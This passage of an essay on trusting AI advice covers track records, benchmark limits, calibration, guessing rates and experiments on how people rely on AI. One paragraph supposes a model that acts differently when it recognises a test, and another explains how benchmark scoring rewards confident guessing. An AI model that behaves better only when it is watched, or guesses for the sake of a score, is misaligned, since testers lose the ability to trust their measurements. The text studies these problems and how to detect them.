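| All medical questions | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% | 89–91% |
| Hand complaints | 400 | 340 | 85% | 81–88% |
| Numb hand with a sore neck | 12 | 7 | 58% | 32–81% |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. Here that group is hand complaints, because the narrower group has only twelve cases, too few to rely on. Those twelve are still evidence, so the patient could start from the 85% for hand complaints and adjust it. If she treats the 85% as 20 cases with 17 right, adding the twelve, 7 of them right, gives 24 right out of 32, or 75%.

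Her choice of 20 reflects how much she expects a sore neck to matter. If she thought it was irrelevant, she would give the 85% far more weight, just as she would ignore a low score among patients with red hair. But she knows nothing about nerves, so she is badly placed to judge how much a sore neck matters, which she needs to do to read the record correctly.

She may also miss differences unrelated to anatomy. A doctor who writes a test question usually includes the facts needed to answer it, but the patient didn't mention her neck. The chatbot's 85% accuracy may reflect how well it does when someone else has already worked out which facts matter.

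Human track records raise the same difficulty. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that success in making electric cars might be evidence of future success with electric helicopters, and that it is complicated to say in general what belongs in a record. She adds that a top scientist may have a worse record than her colleagues because she attempts only very hard questions. Two records can be compared fairly only if both sources faced similar questions.

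### Uneven ability

When judging people, we fill such gaps by assuming that someone good at one task will be good at related ones. A neurologist who can diagnose a rare nerve disorder can almost certainly recognise carpal tunnel syndrome. This assumption is less safe for AI systems, which can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar to an outsider.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures this unevenness in the company's own coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 the agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are technical jobs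 at the same company, so someone who had seen only the agents' monitoring work might reasonably have trusted them to write that code.

An average success rate over the two kinds of task would depend on the mix, so it wouldn't show how well the agents do either one. With the same abilities, they would succeed 52% of the time if half the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, but 74% of the time if nine in ten were monitoring. OpenAI reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March, but warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. As people learn what an agent is good at and give it more of those tasks, its success rate can rise faster than its abilities improve.

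The record in physics is better but has a similar limit. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. Even if we treat these problems as a random sample, that score is compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to over 99%. Each agent also attempted the full set only once under each condition.

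Each problem also had a definite answer that a tester could check, and Chandra and colleagues note that such problems are much easier to find in some fields than in others. They also think that physicists need to choose good questions and turn them into calculations, and that current agents are worse at this. So the 98% is a reason to defer to GPT-6 Astra on a well-posed calculation, but little reason to defer to it on whether a line of research is promising. Most benchmarks have this bias towards checkable questions.

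Some of the mistakes also show how a familiar question can mislead a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper online and used its starting data instead of the data specified in the problem. It did not make this mistake without web access. Two other models applied formulas for five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional problem. Similarly, a chatbot with an excellent record on textbook cases could still be unreliable for the patient, because it might answer the textbook case that her symptoms resemble and overlook the detail that makes hers different.

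### When the record describes something else

A record can also stop applying when the model changes. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in the Gemini app in November 2026. Someone who had chosen the app because of Argon's test results was then using a model that those results did not cover. The old results still give some evidence about Neon, though it is weak, because Google probably used similar methods to build both models.

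Testers may also run a model in a way that ordinary users never do. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they use to reason before answering. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that it ran Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, which cost $10.04 per task on its general index. A company could not spend this much on every question from free users for long, so the patient may be getting the same model at a lower setting.

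A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Exam questions are easy to spot because they tend to contain a tidy case history and four options. If a model has learned in training that such questions are scored, it might reason about them more carefully than about a rambling message describing a numb thumb. Testers can check for this by rewriting exam questions as ordinary messages and seeing whether accuracy falls. The concern is greater for habits than for knowledge, because a model cannot display knowledge it lacks, even in a test. For example, a model could make a habit of admitting ignorance whenever a test seems to penalise guessing, but give confident guesses the rest of the time.

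Answer keys can be wrong too. Chandra and colleagues at first overcounted GPT-6 Astra's failures. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions to several of them. After the physicists corrected these errors, the model's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

Errors in the answer key distort scores most for the best models. If the key is wrong on 3 questions out of 50, a perfect solver scores 94%, while a weaker model that makes the same mistakes as the key gets credit for them. Testers have a reason to check the key when a good model disagrees with it, but not when the two agree, so shared errors are harder to find. A model would rarely match a wrong key by accident on the physics problems, whose answers are mostly long decimals. Such matches are more likely on a medical test with four options,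 especially if the model learned from the same textbooks as the doctors who wrote the key.

Better models make this problem worse, because fewer people can check their work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 review of public models, states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

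Deferring to people with the best records can make a community's beliefs less accurate, even when those records are scored perfectly. Huang simulated scientists who try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates her opinion with some random error, and sees how accurately everyone has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also move towards the opinions of those with the best records. The second group ended up with less accurate beliefs, and its most influential members were less reliably its most accurate ones. Huang attributes this to the group settling too early on the opinions of a few people.

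The simulation suggests a risk in scoring AI systems, although it contains none. If the doctors who write answer keys start consulting the chatbot with the best record, the keys will match the chatbot's answers more often, and its score will rise whether or not it has become more accurate.

### Calibration and discrimination

A record of past accuracy describes a group of answers. If the chatbot gives the patient a diagnosis with a stated confidence of 80%, she also has a figure for that particular answer. To interpret it, she needs to know how often the chatbot's diagnoses are correct when it states 80% confidence.

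A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% are correct. The usual measure of how far a source falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

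ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the fraction of answers in that bin that are right, and conf(*b*) is their average stated confidence. Alice, the weather forecaster, was miscalibrated only on the 20 days out of 60 when she was 75% confident of rain. It rained on 70% of those days, so her ECE is 20/60 × 5 percentage points, or about 1.7 points.

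A low ECE does not guarantee that stated confidence is useful. Two hypothetical chatbots, Flat and Graded, each get 90 out of 100 answers right. Flat states 90% confidence every time. Graded states 99% confidence on 80 answers, of which 79 are right, and 55% on the other 20, of which 11 are right. Flat's ECE is zero and Graded's is 0.2 points, so both are well calibrated.

But Graded also shows the user which answers to check. Its 20 doubtful answers contain nine of its ten errors. If she has those 20 corrected by someone who knows the right answers, only one error will remain among the 100 answers. With Flat, she has to pick 20 answers at random, so on average she will find two errors and miss eight.

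Graded is better at discrimination, which means telling right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect source scores 1, Graded scores 0.89, and Flat scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

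Anyone with a good enough record of a system's past answers can correct for its poor calibration. Suppose Graded had stated 95% instead of 55% on its 20 doubtful answers. Its ECE would have risen to a poor 8.2 points, but a user who knew its record could read 95% as 55%. This would not work for Flat, because relabelling its 90% would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A developer that reports only a low ECE therefore leaves out how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters more to someone deciding which answers to check.

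Real models seem to fall between Flat and Graded. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues that found an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. That study measured confidence by asking a model the same question several times and seeing how much the meaning of its answers varied. The 2026 paper also gives an example in which the confidence signal is well calibrated but a quarter of the answers are wrong. To cut the errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

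Calibration also has a reference-class problem. Suppose the patient's chatbot states 80% confidence on 100 questions about wrists and 100 about necks, and gets 95 of the wrist questions and 65 of the neck questions right. It is right on 80% overall, so its ECE is zero. But the patient does not know whether she has a wrist problem or a neck problem, so she cannot tell which accuracy rate applies to her. The 80% on her screen reflects how the chatbot did on other people's questions, even though it looks specific to her.

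### How often do models guess?

Most chatbots do not attach a confidence percentage to an answer unless the user asks, but the user can see whether the chatbot answers or admits that it does not know. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test reports the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but "guessing rate" is a clearer name.

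The rates differ greatly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon. The last two columns show how often the answers a model gives would be right if it could answer 60% or 20% of the questions and its guessing rate stayed the same.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate | Stated answers right, if it can answer 60% (assumed) | Stated answers right, if it can answer 20% (assumed) |
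|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | 72% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 93% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 97% | 86% |

To see where the 72% comes from, take 100 questions. The model answers 60 correctly and cannot answer the other 40. It guesses on 59% of those, which is 23.6 questions, and gets them wrong. (Lucky guesses are already among the 60.) So it states 83.6 answers, of which 60 are right. In general, if a model can answer a fraction *a* of the questions and has a guessing rate *g*, the fraction of its stated answers that are right is

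*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*)

According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), High is Argon's top setting, so the two effort labels do not mean that the Gemini models had an easier test.

The 60% is close to what strong models achieve on this test. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, so about 93% and 96% of their stated answers were right. The article does not give Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy, but we can estimate it. Both Gemini models' overall scores match their percentage of right answers minus their percentage of wrong ones. If Opus 5.5 was scored the same way, its score of 48 and guessing rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest.

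On these figures, Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong ones. A quiz contestant who loses nothing by guessing should prefer Opus 5.5. The patient can take an unanswered question to a doctor, so she would probably prefer Carbon, as long as it also gives fewer wrong answers to questions about hands.

However, she should not choose a chatbot by its guessing rate alone, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on the test in September 2026 was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The last column of the table also shows that a low rate gives less protection on subjects the model knows poorly. If Argon knew the answers to only 20% of the questions on some subject, about one in seven of the answers it gave would be wrong.

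The rates also change quickly between versions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% to 51%. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, but its guessing rate was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October. Somebody who upgraded for better overall performance would have got a model that guesses more often when it lacks the answer.

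### Why do models guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such errors to both main stages of training.

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the simpler task if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. So a model that sorts badly must also produce errors. In the simplest case, where nobody has asked the model anything, they prove that

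err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in what the model produces, and err_sort is its error rate when half of the statements it sorts are true. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might make. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration in the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text, and Kalai and colleagues argue it is small after pretraining.

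A model can't sort true statements from false ones by pattern when the facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

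The result does not show that a finished chatbot has to guess. A system that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, though it would imitate its training text very poorly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But they counted any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, which presumably includes an honest "I don't know". Their proof therefore rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but it does not rule out one that says "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

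The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who compete for benchmark scores have a reason to build the one that guesses.

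Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. If the scoring deducts *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above *k* / (1 + *k*). Guessing therefore raises the expected score only above 50% confidence when the penalty is one point, and only above 90% when it is nine. The right penalty depends on how bad a mistake would be, so it should be higher for a medical chatbot than for a trivia game.

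Human raters can make the problem worse. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can then earn more reward by inventing a plausible answer than by saying it does not know.

Models have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues that found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The differences between the models in the table above suggest that developers have some control over whether a model declines to answer when it would be wrong. Argon and Carbon are among the most capable models in the world, and they decline to answer most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

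### What reaches the user

A model's confidence can help users only if it reaches them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compares a model's own confidence in its answers, which users could not see, with the confidence of people who had read the model's explanations of those answers. Its "calibration gap" is the difference in calibration error between the two, and its "discrimination gap" is the difference in AUROC. For the three models tested, which are now old, people's confidence was generally worse calibrated than the model's, and people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

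Steyvers and colleagues then chose the type of explanation to fit the model's own confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, though the evidence for a narrower discrimination gap was very strong for two and moderate for the third. The answers were no more accurate than before, so the improvement came entirely from how the models presented them. People's confidence was still generally worse calibrated than the models'.

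Suppose Graded presented all 100 of its answers in the same assured style, and a user was 95% confident in each one as a result. Her calibration error would be 5 points, compared with 0.2 for Graded, and her AUROC would be 0.5. She would have to pick answers to check at random, as she would with Flat, and 20 checks would find two of the ten errors. If Graded had stated its confidence in each answer, she could have found nine with the same number of checks.

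## How well do people choose when to follow an AI?

A chatbot's stated confidence in each answer helps a patient only if she accepts the good answers and doubts the bad ones. Researchers test how well people do this by giving them questions with known answers, along with AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Measuring reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which worked this way. A participant over-relies on the AI if she accepts wrong advice and under-relies on it if she rejects right advice. Her reliance is appropriate if she does neither.

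Researchers need the first answer because people often agree with an AI that has had no influence on them. Suppose the patient blames her wrist, the chatbot does too, and she keeps that answer. Traditional measures count this as appropriate reliance if the answer is right and as over-reliance if it is wrong, even though she would have given the same answer without the chatbot. About half of the 22 experiments instead used two measures, proposed by Max Schemmer and colleagues, that cover only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong.

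In the earlier example, the patient was right 70% of the time and the chatbot 90%, with independent errors. In 100 questions they disagree on 34, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those. What she does with the 34 determines her results:

| What she does when they disagree | Final answers that match the chatbot's | Final answers that are right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
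| Always keeps her own answer | 66% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Accepts the chatbot's in 27 cases picked at random | 93% | 86% | 79% | 21% |
| Always accepts the chatbot's | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts the chatbot's exactly when it is right | 93% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who agrees with a good adviser 93% of the time may therefore have excellent judgement or none. The relative measures distinguish these cases. If she accepts advice at random, the measures add up to 100%, however much she accepts. Only a total above 100% shows that she can tell good advice from bad.

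Raees and Papangelis do not count simply going along with an accurate system as appropriate reliance. That is fair as a description of the user's skill, but these experiments define over-reliance by whether the advice was wrong, which she does not know when she decides. If nothing distinguishes the 7 bad answers from the 27 good ones, she does best to accept them all, and her 7 mistakes can still be warranted deference.

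### Judging the price of a used car

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience buying or assessing used cars, but none were professionals. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had independently decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 12 of each participant's 16.

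There were four groups of 60. The first saw only the AI's overall verdict. The second also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The third saw the overall verdict with a short explanation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference | Final answers right |
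|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Overall, participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of listings. They rejected correct advice on 20.8% of listings and incorrect advice on 9.7%. Since the AI was right on 75% of listings, they rejected about 28% of its correct advice (20.8 out of 75) and about 39% of its incorrect advice (9.7 out of 25).

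Appropriate reliance, which in this task is just the share of final answers that were right, rose from 61.8% in the first group to 66.9% in the last. But the fourth column of the table shows that participants hardly got better at telling good advice from bad. They mostly just followed the AI more. If an AI is right with probability *a* on questions with two answers, and people follow both its right and its wrong advice *x* points more often, the share of right answers changes by

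*x*(2*a* − 1)

With *a* at 75%, that is half of *x*. The last group followed the AI 9.3 points more often than the first, which alone would raise accuracy by about 4.6 points. Accuracy actually rose by 5.1 points.

Participants also took agreement between the separate photograph and specification verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When they agreed, displaying them raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of errors participants caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, displaying them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues point out that both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, as a second chatbot's answer can.

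### Would it have been better to follow every time?

Participants would have got 75% right if they had accepted every AI verdict. They averaged 63.9%, and even the best group was 8 percentage points below 75%. Given how often they accepted good and bad advice, they would have done better by always following any AI that was right on more than about 58% of listings.

Participants who overrode the AI were right only 32% of the time, but they needed to be right more than half the time to gain from doing so. This favours the track-record argument for preemption.

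However, the participants' doubts were a weak sign that the AI was wrong, since it was right in 78% of the cases where they followed it and 68% of the cases where they overrode it. They would have done best to accept every verdict, with slightly less confidence in the ones that looked wrong. This fits the total evidence view better than preemption, because their own reasons still affect how confident they should be. Their mistake was to give those reasons enough weight to change the answer.

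It is also unclear whether the participants had good grounds to defer. They received no feedback on their answers, so they could not learn from experience that the AI was right three times in four. If people have no reason to think the AI is more likely to be right than they are, it may be reasonable for them to override it, even when doing so makes them less accurate. The participants were also paid a fixed £2.50 however well they did, so they had little incentive to look hard at each car.

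Every group had an AI, and participants saw its advice from the start, without first recording an answer of their own. We therefore can't tell how well they would have done alone, or how many of those who "followed" the AI had reached the same verdict themselves.

### When the advice is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say ten cents, but the answer is five. In the first of three experiments, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to about half.

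People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with the chatbot got 71.0% right where it was accurate and 31.5% where it was wrong, including questions on which they did not consult it. Those with the chatbot were also more confident overall (77% against 65%), even though it was wrong about half the time.

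Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as accepting AI's answers uncritically in place of one's own reasoning. But any deference, including the warranted kind, would make people's accuracy rise and fall with the AI's. Someone who sensibly trusts a thermometer will also be wrong if a researcher secretly tampers with it, and Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. The result is more worrying because these participants could have checked the answer by adding a ten-cent ball to a $1.10 bat and getting $1.20, while the patient has no such test for her median nerve.

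The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants did not give their own answers first, so some may have agreed with the chatbot rather than deferred to it. The chatbot does not seem to have lowered their overall scores. If the chatbot was right on half the questions, participants averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone.

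Nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, but experts make similar mistakes, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

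Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures how much flawed recommendations lowered performance compared with error-free ones, but not whether physicians would have done better with no recommendations.

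*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

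### When people give the advice too little weight

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians, some of whom could use an LLM as well as their ordinary resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it, so those who did have it missed most of the improvement available to them.

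This doesn't necessarily mean that they read good advice and rejected it. A physician who asked the model a narrow question may never have seen the diagnosis it would have given for the whole case. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that reliance scores also often fail to capture when AI helps clinicians and when it does not. For example, a physician might reject the model's diagnosis but order a useful test because of it.

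Mishra and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone.

People can trust an AI too much and too little in the same task. The participants who judged used cars followed 61% of the bad advice and rejected 28% of the good. Because the AI was usually right, they made more errors by rejecting good advice (about 21 per 100 listings) than by following bad advice (about 15). If they treated advice the same way when an AI was right 95% of the time, they would make about 26 errors by rejecting good advice and only 3 by following bad advice. Those 3 could still matter more than the other 26 if one of them were a missed cancer, for example.

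### Following more or choosing better

A change in conditions may make people's answers more accurate because they get better at telling right advice from wrong, or only because they follow a good adviser more. We can tell these apart by looking at right and wrong advice separately. The table does this for two changes that Mishra and colleagues tested and two that Shaw and Nave tested in later experiments, with 485 and 450 participants. Shaw and Nave's figures are for questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

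| What changed | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts added (used cars) | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | 11.7 → 10.5 points |
| Explanations added (used cars) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 9.9 → 12.3 points |
| 30-second limit per question | 80.3% → 67.4% | 74.6% → 72.3% | 5.7 → −4.9 points |
| Payment for right answers, with feedback | 87.6% → 92.2% | 80.0% → 57.7% | 7.6 → 34.5 points |

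Only the last change clearly improved discrimination. For the other three, the change in the difference was small enough to be chance.

Participants in that last condition earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after every question whether they were right. They caught 42% of the chatbot's errors, compared with 20% for the others. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Feedback could have shown participants that the chatbot was unreliable, and payment could have made checking worth the effort. When they had to answer without AI, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 42% for the control group, so they probably caught more errors partly because they were solving more of the problems themselves.

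Raees and Papangelis also report that higher stakes can reduce over-reliance, because people check more when a right answer is worth the effort. For example, they take more care with an email to their boss than with classifying the mood of a tweet. The patient's stakes are already high, but she can't examine her own nerve. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier research found that whether people can verify a claim for themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they get an explanation. The patient also rarely gets feedback, and when she does, it may arrive months after the advice.

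People under a 30-second limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often, on 50% of questions instead of 54%, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people depend more on AI. The limit lowered accuracy by about 13 points with the chatbot available and 14 without it. Frequent users under time pressure got 71% right when the chatbot was accurate and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 33% for people working alone. A patient in a hurry therefore has more to gain from a good adviser but less chance to notice a bad answer.

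The evidence is mixed on whether displaying an AI's uncertainty helps people decide when to follow it. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, while Mishra and colleagues cite several experiments in which information about how likely the advice was to be right helped people tell good advice from bad. The results may differ partly because the quality of the information differed. People can use Graded's 55% and 99% to choose which answers to follow, but they can't do this with Flat because it displays 90% beside every answer.

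Explanations have a similar record. Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, which was barely statistically significant, and found no sign that they made participants better at detecting errors. They also cite a review of earlier experiments in which AI advice improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that, compared with physicians without a model, physicians reading radiology cases were 5.0 points more accurate with a model's standard answer and 2.5 points more accurate with a list of possible diagnoses. Neither gain was statistically significant. Explanations do seem to help when their flaws are visible. In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues mention, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong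 answers specifically.

"Cognitive forcing" makes users think before they accept advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis count it among the measures that help, though Mishra and colleagues note that it requires more effort from users. In most experiments, participants give their own answer first, so the results may underestimate how much people over-rely on chatbots in daily life, where the chatbot usually answers first.

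A measure that reduces over-reliance may also increase under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions as helpful, citing an experiment by Lu, Wang and Yin among others. Mishra and colleagues describe the same experiment less favourably, because a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. Suppose doctors use a system that is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If a second opinion raised the share of advice they reject by 10 percentage points, for both right and wrong advice, then in every 100 cases they would correct one more of the system's errors and replace nine more of its right answers with wrong ones.

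## When does deference to an AI bypass a person's reasoning?

Experiments on reliance measure how often people follow good and bad advice, but they rarely show how the advice changed anyone's mind. Suppose a patient's chatbot answers in a calm, assured tone, cites a medical society, and tells her that she has described her symptoms unusually well. She believes its diagnosis, but she may have been persuaded by the citation, the tone, or the compliment. A common view in philosophy is that influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's reasoning, meaning that it changes her belief in a way that does not depend on her capacity to respond to reasons.

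People who test AI systems use similar definitions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influencing people by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. They say one way to do this is to exploit heuristics, the quick rules of thumb people use to make judgements. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with emotional framing that works through "peripheral cues".

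People trust experts almost entirely through heuristics. A patient believes her neurologist because he has a diploma on the wall, other doctors send him their patients, and he sounds sure. She has not assessed his knowledge of neurology and could not. If influencing people through such heuristics is manipulation, then nearly every doctor manipulates nearly every patient. This test is no use for judging chatbots because it cannot distinguish the neurologist from a con artist.

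This problem also affects measurement. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that scores how manipulative models are in conversation, has a category called "authority faking". It covers a model that uses outside endorsement to make its position harder to challenge, rather than persuading through logic. The endorsement does not have to be false, despite the category's name, so a chatbot that truthfully told the patient that a medical guideline recommends a splint could count as authority faking.

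### Three readings of "bypass"

On the simplest reading, an influence bypasses a person's reasoning if the person does not deliberate. The standard examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising, imagined as working much better than they really do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this reading is too narrow. Someone can manipulate a friend with a guilt trip, or by making her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice, and she may deliberate for days before giving in. The reading is also too broad, because it includes a patient who glances at a doctor's badge and believes him without deliberating.

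An influential variant, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers subliminal messages but leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. It also risks counting innocent influence as manipulation. The patient may never notice that her neurologist's steady voice reassured her, and his voice may be steady only because he has seen 2,000 such hands.

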